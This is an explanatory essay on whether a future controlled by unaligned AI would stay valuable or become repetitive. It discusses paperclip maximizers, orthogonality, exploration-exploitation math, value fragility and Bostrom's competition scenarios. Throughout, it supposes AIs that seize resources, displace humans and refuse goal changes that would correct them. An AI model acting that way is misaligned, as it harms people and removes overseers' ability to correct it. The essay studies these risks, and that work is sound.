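# Would a future run by AI keep what humans value, or become uniform and dull?

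## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI-dominated future is a long-run future in which AI systems, not humans, decide how most resources are used. Most writing about such a future deals with how humanity might lose control and whether anyone would survive. A smaller literature, in philosophy journals, essays and AI risk forums, deals with what would come afterwards. The AIs might go on doing science, build on an enormous scale, play, and make things that a human would admire, or they might fill the space they control with one dull thing. People who agree about the danger can disagree sharply about what would follow, partly because they make different predictions and partly because they mean different things by "dull".

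In 2022, a user called agentofuser asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, to assume that all humans were dead. Agentofuser asked whether he still expected "the boring paperclip kind of AGI to eat all reachable resources", or whether there was some chance of a result that humans might find "amusing or cool in some way". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any mental work a human can.) Agentofuser suggested two possible sources of such a result. The first was the "inscrutable large float vectors", the billions of numbers that make up a trained neural network. People can read these numbers only in part, and they might encode odd desires. The second was the speed of light, which would make it hard for an AI spread over many stars to keep its parts coordinated, so the parts might diverge. Agentofuser called such parts "godshatter", Yudkowsky's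 name for human desires, which he regards as the scattered fragments of evolution's single criterion, reproduction. Yudkowsky answered: "Yep and nope respectively. That's not how anything works."

On 20 April 2022, David Udell's *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* brought the exchange to LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI. An "unaligned" AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the "singularity" is the runaway growth of machine intelligence that would put it in charge. Udell was at first puzzled by Yudkowsky's confidence but came to share it, reasoning that training would not produce values even close to human ones.

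One commenter was not persuaded and thought that a great many things would strike some human or other as cool, citing an instinctive reaction: "warp drives and dyson spheres, wow cool". (A Dyson sphere is a set of collectors around a star that captures most of its light.) The commenter added that finding an outcome cool is not the same as valuing it much. The person who replied agreed that a universe of AIs expanding at close to the speed of light would be "at least slightly cool", but said that the idea of a space empire already reflects a lot of what humans care about, and that the real thing might not resemble it. "Maybe large-scale instrumentally efficient behavior in our world is really boring", they wrote, and would keep none of "the cool bits" of science fiction.

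Whether that doubt is right depends on what efficient behaviour is efficient *for*, and here a stranger to the field needs a few concepts.

### Ends, means and paperclips

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps to achieve a final goal. For most people, money is an instrumental goal, wanted for something else such as a house or early retirement. *David Udell's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, describes people who act as if acquiring money were an end in itself, and who stare blankly when asked what they would do with plenty of money and time.

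People can value the same activity for itself or for what it brings them. One astronomer maps the sky out of love for it, and another because a mining company pays for the map. Their maps may be equally good, but once the company has all the information it can use, the second astronomer stops and the first continues. Much of the argument about AI-dominated futures concerns activities like this, which humans value for themselves and an AI might value only while they serve its other goals. Instrumental efficiency, which the LessWrong reply suggested might be boring, means getting the most of one's final goal from each unit of matter, energy and time.

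Agents with very different final goals often want the same means. Someone saving to open a bakery, someone training for the Himalayas and someone fighting a lawsuit would all like more money, better health and more free time. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made this into a general thesis about AI, known as instrumental convergence, that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. The usual examples are energy, knowledge and safety from interference. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) in 2014, argued that this would make a superintelligent AI slightly more predictable than one might fear, since one could guess at its means without knowing its ends. One critic of the thesis, Sharadin, argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental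 Convergence* that Bostrom's version cannot work without an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Such an account would have to settle, for instance, whether any step that raises the odds of success counts, or only one that fits the goal in some closer way.

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only final goal is that as many paperclips as possible exist. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, Yudkowsky first mentioned it on a mailing list for futurists. Paperclips suited the example because nobody has strong feelings about them and nobody is likely to build such a machine. The AI makes itself more intelligent so that it can make more paperclips, then turns the Earth and growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It bears humans no malice, but it can use the atoms they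 are made of.

Multicore and colleagues record that Yudkowsky has since explained the story as one in which the makers gave the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary from a human point of view. Many readers have instead taken it for a story about a badly worded order, in which a factory owner asks for paperclips and gets too many. The new title refers to "squiggles", tiny molecular shapes of no use to anyone, to make the intended meaning clearer. The paperclip thus stands for any goal that humans find worthless. On the same account, such a goal leaves out everything else that people want for its own sake, including "life, love, and variety". In a related image, an AI that took smiles for happiness covers a galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Writers on the subject use "tiling" to mean filling space with copies of one pattern judged best by some standard.

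The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent AI could still want something that seems stupid to humans. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible minds can vary freely. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky supposes that aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. Humans would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would still remember to grow food, and they would do any research that helped. He argues that if a mind can reason well about making paperclips for pay, it can reason equally well about making them because it wants paperclips.

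The thesis concerns which minds are possible and does not predict which ones people will build. It holds that for nearly any goal, whether kindness or maximizing paperclips, some capable AI design could have it, though not necessarily every design. This rules out the idea that a sufficiently clever AI would recognize that its goal was pointless and adopt a better one. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and does not want them now. An AI that wants paperclips can likewise foresee that changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips.

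Some philosophers disagree, either because they hold that anyone who truly understands what is right must be motivated by it, or because they define intelligence so that only an agent with reasonable ends counts as intelligent. Yudkowsky thinks that defining intelligence this way makes no practical difference, because an agent capable of building Dyson spheres will build them whatever anyone calls it.

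### What "interesting" might mean

Participants in the LessWrong thread understood the word "interesting" differently. One wondered why anybody should care whether interesting things happen in a future with no humans left to be interested. Another replied that "interesting" only meant "valuable by our lights in some respect, even if only slightly". The first had taken the word literally, having seen people claim that interesting things are better than none even if no sentient being ever takes an interest in them. The discussion involved at least four questions, which can have different answers.

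One question is whether there would be large and intricate works. A distant astronomer could in principle answer it with a telescope, because it is about objects. The works people have in mind include megastructures, which are artificial structures on the scale of a planet or larger. *What kinds of grand futures are there?* lists the settlement of the Milky Way, with room for at least 10<sup>29</sup> people, settlement across intergalactic distances, with room for at least 10<sup>38</sup>, and Dyson spheres, which would supply the whole energy output of a star and vast living space. Those figures count inhabitants, but an AI might want the energy and have no use for the living space. Wanting such works also doesn't mean anyone could build them soon. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become but have rarely worked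 out how difficult a Dyson sphere is.

Continuing variety means that different kinds of thing keep existing side by side, or that new kinds keep appearing. Something can be huge and intricate even if nothing new is ever added to it. Whether a future has variety depends somewhat on how finely one looks. A billion paperclip factories on a billion asteroids would differ in their details, because the asteroids do, but few people would call that variety. A future with many AIs with different goals would be a more plausible example. One commenter in the LessWrong thread thought that an AI might come out of training with several nonhuman values and carry all of them forward.

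Whether a human observer would find the result beautiful or absorbing depends on which human one imagines and how long they look. In most of the futures under discussion, the observer is imaginary. The commenter who liked warp drives was giving a first response to an idea, and the same person might soon get bored if given a thousand years to tour identical star systems. The bar is also low if *some* human only has to find *something* cool. Another participant in the thread warned against confusing "somewhat interesting" with a future that keeps much of what humanity values.

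The last question is whether the future would be good, and for whom. A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. Humans are moral patients, most people would say dogs are too, and some AIs might be. An AI-dominated future could be very bad for the humans it displaced but very good for the AIs living in it. The participant who had been asked to explain "interesting" was worried about this, and wrote that if humanity does not live to be happy in the distant future, a happy civilization of AIs would still be better than an empty universe of paperclips.

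The answers can differ widely for a single future. Suppose that a paperclip maximizer surrounds the Sun with collectors and spends the next billion years using the power to turn the planets into identical paperclips. This future certainly contains large works, and a human who could watch the collectors go up would probably be riveted. But nothing new happens after that, and if the AI itself has no welfare, the project is good for nobody. Suppose instead that ten billion artificial minds sit in plain boxes underground, each living through the same contented afternoon again and again. There is nothing to see and no variety, but if those minds are moral patients and their contentment is real, this future contains a good deal of welfare. A war between rival AI civilizations could give an onlooker endless invention and spectacle while making everyone taking part miserable.

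### Where people stand

Yudkowsky's "nope" represents the view that an AI which pursues almost any goal efficiently will eventually repeat whatever serves that goal best, and that humans would find nothing of value in the result. Others doubt the premise of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, and expect competition among many AIs to determine which activities survive. Some hold that efficiency itself requires the things people admire, because any capable goal-seeker needs science, engineering and many different minds. The essay *Varieties of Doom* represents the view that AIs raised on human culture would want some of the same things humans want, and for their own sake. A commenter in the LessWrong thread went further and suggested that human values may be "more generic than they appear", an outgrowth of curiosity and the pursuit of power that other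 minds might share.

People also disagree about what makes a future valuable. Some think that great works or variety make a universe better even if nobody is there to enjoy them. Others think that only the lives of moral patients count, so they would rank a monotonous future with happy lives above one that has great works but nobody in it.

A person can hold several of these views at once. Someone may expect AIs to build Dyson spheres around every star in the galaxy and still answer agentofuser as Yudkowsky did, since the paperclip maximizer in his account of orthogonality could build them too.

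## The argument that efficiency ends in repetition

Yudkowsky had published his reasons for expecting a dull future long before agentofuser asked him about it, mostly in two 2009 essays, *In Praise of Boredom* and *Value is Fragile*. In 2025 he and Nate Soares made the argument again in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that humans want a steady supply of new things for its own sake, while an efficient agent without this desire would look for new things only as long as the likely improvement justified the effort. Each further search tends to bring a smaller improvement than the last, so the agent would eventually settle on the best method it had found and use it for the rest of time.

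### Boredom as a human want

Yudkowsky singles out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would take away most of the future's value. He uses "boredom" to mean both a dislike of repetition and a desire for something new.

Yudkowsky distinguishes repetition that bores people from repetition that does not. Nobody wants a change from breathing or from obeying the same laws of physics every day. People do tire of playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers*, and slightly changing the colour of a few pixels each time would not help. He suggests that repetition is harmless at the lowest level, in processes too simple to vary, and at the highest, in activities such as thinking that are general enough to allow endless variation. In between, people want a "steady trickle of mid-level novelty". Something is novel in this sense if it contains something to learn that earlier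 insights did not cover.

To show how much depends on the level of description, Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program. Every game seems different to it, with new opponents and new traps, and it is never bored. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and it sees the same routines evaluate every position and sort every list of moves. Yudkowsky admits to a "small unreasonable fear" that fully understanding intelligence would make his own experience seem repetitive in the same way, though he does not expect it to.

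On his account, the taste for novelty began as a means to survival. Animals that explored unfamiliar things found food and avoided dangers, so evolution favoured those that enjoyed exploring. People inherited this enjoyment without the evolutionary reason for it, and novelty became one of their final goals, something they value for its own sake. They enjoy new music that will never help them survive, just as they enjoy sex when they use birth control.

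The first commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* asked whether the essay's concept of boredom was the human one or only Yudkowsky's. Plenty of people, the commenter wrote, are happy to win in the same way year after year, and want a new car for the status, not for anything they might learn from it. Another commenter contrasted people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who must have the next *Final Fantasy*. A third replied that most of those contented lives probably vary more from year to year than they seem to, and that the people living them would find real video-game repetition unbearable. If the first commenter is right, a repetitive future would lose less of what humans want than Yudkowsky thinks. Such a future would be no less likely, though, because if many humans have only a weak taste for novelty, there is little reason to expect it in every mind.

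### What information is worth

Yudkowsky describes a paperclip maximizer that would put some of its resources into research on better ways to make paperclips or to harvest energy and matter from stars, and the rest into harvesting and manufacture. Research would take a large share early on, because every later paperclip would benefit from it. Manufacture might not begin until after a long period of harvesting. The AI would always use the best method it knew. As its research turned up less, the AI would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips.

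Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind can have reason to investigate things without taking joy in discovery. They are replying to a common objection that a mind without curiosity would get stuck in a rut and overlook something important. They agree that a mind that never investigated anything would do badly, and might even die because it didn't know some fact. But instead of relying on joy, an agent can estimate the *value of information*, which is how much better it expects to do if it learns something before it decides.

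Suppose an AI gets 1,000 paperclips from each kilogram of steel. It thinks of a new method that has a 10% chance of yielding 1,200 and a 90% chance of yielding only 900. Switching without testing would be a mistake, because the new method averages 930. If the AI could test the method first, it would switch only if the yield was higher, for an average of 1,020. Knowing the result therefore gains it 20 paperclips per kilogram. If the test uses up enough steel to make 50,000 paperclips, the AI comes out ahead only if it has more than 2,500 kilograms left to process. An AI with a planet's worth of steel would run the test at once, while an AI with a single tonne would not run it at all. Even the first AI would run it only once, because a result it already knows cannot change what it does.

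This works when the agent knows what it might learn, but much useful knowledge comes unexpectedly. Someone might notice an odd patch of soil, dig for no particular reason and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people have hunches about odd soil because investigating certain kinds of thing has been useful before. A mind that didn't feel curiosity could study the same record and adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawks from the bathroom, but investigating discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort, and it could revise the policy as results came in. They also think human curiosity is rather poorly directed. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that lightning meant Thor was angry, and students are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, even though it is much more useful.

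Machine learning experiments show that exploration can arise without a taste for novelty. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents that received no bonus for curiosity still sought out information when their tasks recurred, they could remember earlier ones, and training counted long-run reward. In some settings they did so even when training counted only the reward of the current episode. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) also treats curiosity as instrumental, aiming for agents that gather the information a task requires but don't explore further at the expense of efficiency. Researchers can build in a taste for novelty too. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), game-playing agents earned extra reward for meeting unfamiliar situations and seemed to "never stop exploring". Some of them performed well at the games on the curiosity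 reward alone, so a taste for novelty need not be a handicap. All these systems are much simpler than the minds under discussion.

### Why an AI would not acquire the taste

An AI able to rewrite its own code could give itself a love of discovery, but Yudkowsky and Soares question why it would want to. It would judge the change by its current goals, just as Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people. An AI that wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes can correctly predict that if it came to care about happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it would then use some resources for happiness, leaving fewer for cubes, so it declines the change.

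Curiosity is an even weaker candidate, because the AI already investigates whatever is worth investigating, without needing to enjoy it. Similarly, people open car doors to drive somewhere, and nobody wishes for a drug that would make opening them delightful. The drug would not help them get anywhere, and someone who took it might keep opening and closing the door instead of driving. Even an AI that did want pleasure would have no particular reason to tie it to discovery, when it could feel good all the time.

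The reasoning about titanium cubes also applies to an AI that *starts* with a taste for novelty. If it wants variety for its own sake, it should refuse to remove that taste, because doing so would lead to less variety. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient, unless it preferred to keep it. They also allow that large language models might pick up some instrumental habits as final goals, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about what to look into, though they would expect these to differ from human curiosity. The argument therefore gives a strong reason to think that an AI indifferent to novelty would stay indifferent, but whether an AI would start that way depends on how people train it.

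### One galaxy of cheesecake

Paperclips are easy to specify, so the search for a better one might be short. As an example of a vaguer goal, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate in advance which cheesecake is best, so it has to make them and try them. It might spend its first million years using up one whole galaxy on every plausible kind, never trying exactly the same one twice. Once it expected almost no gain from further experiments, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the tastiest kind it had found and eat that kind until the end of time.

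The example has several conditions. The AI's score is the number of cheesecakes eaten, weighted by tastiness. Tastiness is hard to work out but does not change once the AI has learned it, and the AI's preferences contain no penalty for boredom. Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not expect a superintelligence to want cheesecake, and that real preferences would probably be "wildly complex".

During the first million years, this future would contain more culinary invention than all of human history, and a visitor who liked cheesecake might think it a wonderful place. But a visitor who arrived at a random time or in a random galaxy would almost certainly find only the winning recipe.

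### How much searching is enough

The figure of one galaxy in a billion is an illustration, but mathematicians have studied such choices in depth. Exploration means trying options to learn about them, and exploitation means repeating the best option known so far. In the textbook problem, a player has a limited number of pulls on a row of levers. Each lever gives a reward that varies from pull to pull around an average the player doesn't know.

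Lattimore and Szepesvári (2020), in *Bandit Algorithms*, analyse a simple rule called explore-then-commit. The player tries each lever *m* times, then picks the one that has paid best and pulls it until the end. Suppose that there are two levers, that their averages differ by a gap *d*, and that the player has *T* pulls in all. (*T* is the horizon.) For large *T*, compared with somebody who knew the better lever from the start, the player loses on average at most about

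*md* + *Td* × e<sup>−*md*²/4</sup>

The first term is the price of exploration: the player pulls the worse lever *m* times and loses *d* each time. The second term covers the risk of choosing wrongly. The chance of this is at most e<sup>−*md*²/4</sup>, and the mistake costs *d* on nearly every remaining pull. A larger *m* raises the first term and shrinks the second. Their sum is smallest when the player tries each lever about

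*m* = (4/*d*²) ln(*Td*²/4)

times, where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms grow very slowly. When *T* becomes a thousand times larger, the logarithm goes up by only about 7.

Suppose the gap is 0.1 and the rewards vary around their averages with a standard deviation of about 1, so that luck easily hides the difference for a while. With a million pulls, the player should try each lever about 3,130 times. Those 6,260 pulls are 0.6% of the total, and every later pull is on the same lever. The chance that it is the wrong lever is at most 1 in 2,500. With a billion pulls, the player should use nearly twice as many for exploration, but they make up only about 0.001% of the total.

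| Gap between levers | Total pulls | Tries of each lever | Share of pulls spent exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 million | 3,130 | 0.63% |
| 0.1 | 1 billion | 5,893 | 0.0012% |
| 0.1 | 1 trillion | 8,656 | 0.0000017% |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 128,756 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 1 billion | 405,065 | 0.081% |
| 0.01 | 1 trillion | 681,376 | 0.00014% |

A smaller gap takes far more exploration to detect, but a small enough gap isn't worth detecting. With a gap of 0.001 and a million pulls, the rule is to try each lever once and then stay with whichever paid more. Similarly, the cheesecake eater stops experimenting when there may still be a better recipe but the improvement would be too small to justify the search.

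So a longer future justifies more exploration in total but a smaller *share* of time spent exploring. On these assumptions, we should expect an AI with billions of years ahead of it to follow the pattern Yudkowsky describes, a burst of research followed by an age of repetition.

The rule requires the player to know both the gap and the horizon, which is unrealistic, but this assumption matters less than some others because other rules do without it. Lattimore and Szepesvári also describe a method that adds a bonus to each lever's estimated payoff, with a larger bonus for a less certain estimate, and always pulls the lever with the highest total. This player never needs to know the gap. It also never commits for good, because a neglected lever's bonus gradually grows until the player tries it again. Exploration continues indefinitely but shrinks to almost nothing as a share of all pulls. With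 a gap of 0.1, the player pulls the worse lever on average at most about 22,000 times in a million pulls and 33,000 times in a billion.

The assumption that the levers and their average payoffs never change is a more serious problem. If the best lever can become the worst overnight, the player has to keep checking, and if somebody keeps adding new levers, there may always be one worth trying. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first galaxy would be enough to test every technology with the slightest chance of helping. In effect, they claim that the list of useful ideas is finite and that an AI could get through it early. That seems plausible for an AI that makes cheesecake, but much less obvious for one whose goal depends on solving ever harder problems in mathematics or outwitting rivals who are also learning. Perfect play in games offers some evidence either way. Others reply that something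 like boredom is useful to any capable agent.

The mathematical conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that rewards add up, so that the millionth pull of a lever is worth as much as the first. If each pull of the same lever were worth a little less than the one before, the player would eventually do better by switching levers, and would keep switching even with nothing left to learn about them. If the goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, every paperclip is worth the same. Making the goal more complex would not by itself change this. An AI might want 200 different things and fit them all into one pattern, but if two copies of the pattern are worth twice as much as one, it has reason to keep making copies.

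Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) reaches a similar result about human moral views. Forethought is a research organization that studies how to navigate the transition to advanced AI. If a moral view adds up the value of separate regions of space and time, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best possible future contains as many copies of it as will fit. The arrangement could be as large as a planet with a long history or as small as a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A well-meaning AI that added up happiness in this way could therefore produce a future as repetitive as the cheesecake eater's.

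### Whether one missing value empties the future

The argument so far is a prediction about what agents do. *Value is Fragile* adds a judgement about the result. Yudkowsky holds that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals in reliable detail. If things go right, he hopes for a galaxy full of strange beings trading unimaginable goods and living lives he could never understand, so he doesn't require the future to look human. But if nobody passes on the human values that make such a place attractive, he expects the future to be "dull" and "pointless", because nothing will be working to prevent that.

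Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with minds that have almost all of human value but lack one part. A mind without boredom finds a single superb experience and replays it forever. Another keeps every human feeling but loses the idea that feelings should be about something real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third lacks only the value of conscious experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He is not certain that this last case is possible. He calls value "fragile" because there is more than one part whose loss alone would leave the future worthless, but he does not say this of every part.

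The fragility claim needs support beyond the repetition argument. Even if an AI without boredom would fill the galaxies with copies of one marvellous afternoon, Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if the later copies add almost nothing to the value of the first. Someone who judges a future by adding up its happy moments would think this one of the best available, and whether repetition is bad in itself is a question for ethics. The example of lost consciousness involves no repetition, since that mind keeps discovering new things. The fragility claim is hardly needed for the paperclip maximizer, whose future lacks nearly everything people care about and would have much value under few moral views. The claim matters for near misses, in which an AI has most of what humans value but lacks a part.

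How much the near misses would be worth depends on how the parts of value combine. If a future is scored from 0 to 1 on happiness, knowledge, friendship and variety, and gets 1 on the first three but 0.01 on variety, then averaging the scores gives a fairly good 0.75, while multiplying them gives 0.01. Forethought uses a multiplicative model to explain how a single flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the expected product is only about 0.03. Even a future better than three quarters of the others scores about 0.034. On this view, a world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the best. But Forethought presents the product as a model that may or may not be right, and does not derive it from anything more basic.

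A mathematical result supports a different part of Yudkowsky's case, that an AI would push a missing value down a long way and not merely neglect it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), model human value as depending on a list of attributes, only some of which are included in the AI's goal. They prove that if the AI's optimization converges, every attribute the goal omits ends up at its minimum. This happens because attributes compete for resources. As long as some matter or energy still supports an omitted attribute, the AI can do better by moving it to an included one. How bad this is for humans depends on how low the minimum is and how much the attribute matters to them.

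An AI might also keep every human value but get the balance between them wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case along with two others. It supposes that researchers can guarantee that an AI's values resemble human ones to some degree, and then let the AI optimize without limit. In one model, the AI cares about every attribute humans care about but may trade them off at different rates. The AI will then end up at a point where no attribute can increase without another falling. But some possible AI that satisfies the guarantee would choose whichever of those points humans like least. In the paper's example, a restaurant AI cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but serves as many meals as it can with no satisfaction at all. By the same reasoning, an AI could value novelty but give it so little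 weight that almost none survived.

In another model by Cross and colleagues, an AI passes a test if its values stay within a small tolerance of human values in all but a small fraction of possible worlds. However small the tolerance and the fraction are, some possible AI passes the test and still drives human value to its lowest level. Cross and colleagues construct one by taking human values almost unchanged and adding a very narrow spike at the world humans consider worst. The test will probably miss the spike, but an AI that optimizes hard enough will find it.

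These results show what could happen, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have no estimate of how likely it is, and that training would not naturally produce the spike. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the same work, presents the results beside Yudkowsky's examples, which differ in that his minds lack a value entirely. The account also mentions that guaranteeing the AI's values stay close to human values in every possible world would exclude the worst cases, but nobody is likely to be able to check that they do.

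Katja Grace had questioned those examples in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*. They describe a person who writes down what humans value and forgets to include consciousness or boredom, which she compares to describing a face and leaving out the nostrils. But engineers no longer describe faces by hand. A system that learns from examples gets faces slightly wrong and still produces something very like a face, and she expects learned values to be imperfect in the same way, without losing everything. One commenter was doubtful, because a maximizer would search for "bugs" in its own model of human morality. This objection has some merit. Errors about unusual faces matter little in a system that produces typical ones, but a system that searches for the highest-scoring face is likely to land on one of those errors. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about AIs that imitate or stop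 at good enough than about AIs that maximize. For a similar reason, Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose from among the best few per cent of actions rather than always taking the very best.

Grace also pointed out that the fragility argument assumes an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its first set of values for ever. If AI becomes influential gradually, people can go on correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than it gains control. She thought that even the values in place at the end might produce a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one imaginable. Her reply does not change the mathematics of the levers, so an AI that wanted nothing but cheesecake would still settle on one recipe. But under gradual change, people might notice what it wanted while it was still experimenting.

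## What competition among AIs would keep and discard

Yudkowsky's cheesecake eater controls a billion galaxies and has no rivals, so it can follow its own plan indefinitely. In a different AI-dominated future, many AIs would compete for the same matter and energy, and nobody would plan the result. AIs that were better at growing, copying themselves and keeping what they had would become more common. Given enough time, the universe would fill with whatever activities helped AIs compete, even if no AI had wanted that.

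Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worked out a pessimistic version of this idea. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to keep producing good things because it has produced minds, language and culture. He thought this record was weaker evidence than it looks. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any observers would live on one of the lucky planets and see a history of progress. And even if progress was close to inevitable until now, it could still stop. Bostrom did not predict that it would, but he described two ways life could keep growing more complex while everything people care about disappeared, and argued that nobody has good grounds for ruling them out.

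### Efficient minds without consciousness or fun

The "mindless outsourcers" begin as uploads, which are human minds that run on computers after a detailed brain scan. Uploads can copy themselves. Engineers also learn to separate minds into modules, such as those for arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload that needs its accounts done rents a specialist arithmetic module because that costs less than maintaining its own. It then rents a language module, and later an executive module that inspects its goals and runs its life. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, but they get less done and slowly fall behind.

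The survivors might be single modules or huge colonies of modules, with no whole minds among them. Bostrom compares the colonies to companies and states. These are very complex and contain people, but most of us do not believe that they feel anything themselves. A society of such things could be far richer and cleverer than ours, yet contain no beings whose welfare matters morally. Bostrom objects that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He would not mind machines replacing biological humans if the machines were conscious, since he thinks a conscious machine can matter as much as a conscious person. Some people, though, would find value even in a world with nobody to benefit.

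All this assumes that whole minds are an inefficient unit, and nobody knows whether they are. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module that had developed alongside it, and both might have to fit the executive module. Competition would then preserve minds of roughly human scope, much as companies employ permanent staff when hiring a stranger for every task would cost more. Bostrom doubts this because human minds evolved under the limits of biological neurons. Brains can't copy skills from one another or exchange signals at high speed, but software can, so the best way to organize thinking may be quite different.

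In the other scenario, "all-work-and-no-fun", the workers stay conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, dancing, philosophy, friendship and scientific discovery among the things that might disappear. People enjoy these things because that enjoyment helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it might not help workers in a digital economy. The most successful workers might do nothing but repetitive drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This future is as monotonous as the cheesecake eater's, but the cheesecake eater repeats itself because it has found what it likes best, while these workers might all dislike what they do.

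Humans already compete, but average incomes have risen over the past two centuries. Bostrom warns that this may not last, because it depends partly on human desires not having adapted to modern circumstances. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, but hardly anyone does. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and an attachment to their children, which was enough to keep them reproducing until contraception let them have sex without having children. Given time, evolution would favor a stronger desire for children. Some cultures already encourage large families. The Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, averaged nine children per woman.

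Human reproduction is also slow, because a child takes about fifteen years to grow up. An upload or an AI could make an adult copy of itself almost at once, and a population of them could double in days. No economy can grow that fast. If nothing limited copying, income per mind would fall until it barely covered the cost of running it, and a mind that took an afternoon off might not be able to pay for its computer.

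### Art and play as display

People also dance, tell jokes and write poetry, none of which has an obvious practical use. The lag between desires and circumstances does not explain this, because people already did many such things in the Stone Age, and many animals do things that look just as useless. A common explanation is that extravagance works as a signal. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry an enormous tail, so peahens can use the tail to judge his health. Similarly, a state that lands people on the Moon shows its rivals what it can do. If AIs also needed to prove their strength to one another, competition might preserve art, games and monuments. This is probably the most hopeful argument about a ruthless AI economy, but Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt it.

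Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying themselves don't have any.

AIs may also be able to prove their claims with fewer resources. A bank judges a loan applicant by their accounts much more than by their watch. Similarly, an AI could let a trusted auditor inspect its code and holdings and vouch for it. Lying would still be difficult, which is what makes a signal reliable, but telling the truth would take far fewer resources than building a monument. This is a strong objection if auditors can understand what they inspect. However, today's neural networks are hard to interpret, and an AI might not want a rival's auditor looking through its plans. Display could therefore survive wherever inspection was unreliable or risky.

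Finally, a display can use a lot of resources and still be worthless. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth. Gang violence can also be a display. Bostrom says future signals might resemble a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. An AI could show its wealth by carving a moon into a cathedral or by dropping the moon into a star, and its rivals would learn much the same from either.

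### A difference of one percentage point

Bostrom calls agents that have kept their consciousness and hobbies "eudaemonic", after the Greek word for a flourishing life. More efficient rivals could outcompete them in two ways. The rivals could take over their resources until the eudaemonic agents died out, as usually happens when one species displaces another. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers as before, while their share of all wealth shrank towards zero.

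Suppose that eudaemonic agents start with 99% of the world's wealth. They spend some of their income on things they enjoy, so their wealth grows by 2% a year, while their rivals reinvest everything and grow by 3%. After *t* years, the ratio of eudaemonic wealth to rival wealth is

99 × (1.02/1.03)<sup>*t*</sup>

| Years | Eudaemonic wealth compared with the start | Eudaemonic share of all wealth |
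|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 7 times | 97.4% |
| 250 | 141 times | 90% |
| 500 | 20,000 times | 43% |
| 1,000 | 400 million times | 0.6% |

Almost nobody would notice the change in the first century. The two sides would draw level after about 470 years, and after a thousand the eudaemonic agents would have about 0.6% of the total, even though nobody had taken anything from them and they were 400 million times richer than at the start. A smaller difference in growth rates would only delay this. If the eudaemonic agents grew by 2.9% a year, the two sides would draw level after about 4,700 years.

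Bostrom considers eudaemonic agents' loss of share a disaster even if none of them is worse off, because their rivals use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more worthwhile lives. The outcome in the last row of the table might be fairly satisfactory to someone who counts only how much good the future contains, but not to someone who compares that amount with how much it could have contained.

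But growth like this can't continue for long. Wealth that grows by 3% a year for a thousand years ends up about seven trillion times larger. Bostrom points out that even a civilization spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain new resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, which soon falls far behind growth at any fixed percentage. Growth rates would have to fall, and competition would become more of a race for unclaimed stars. Bostrom expects the efficient agents to reach most of them first. Once every star had an owner, shares would change only through trade, gifts or force.

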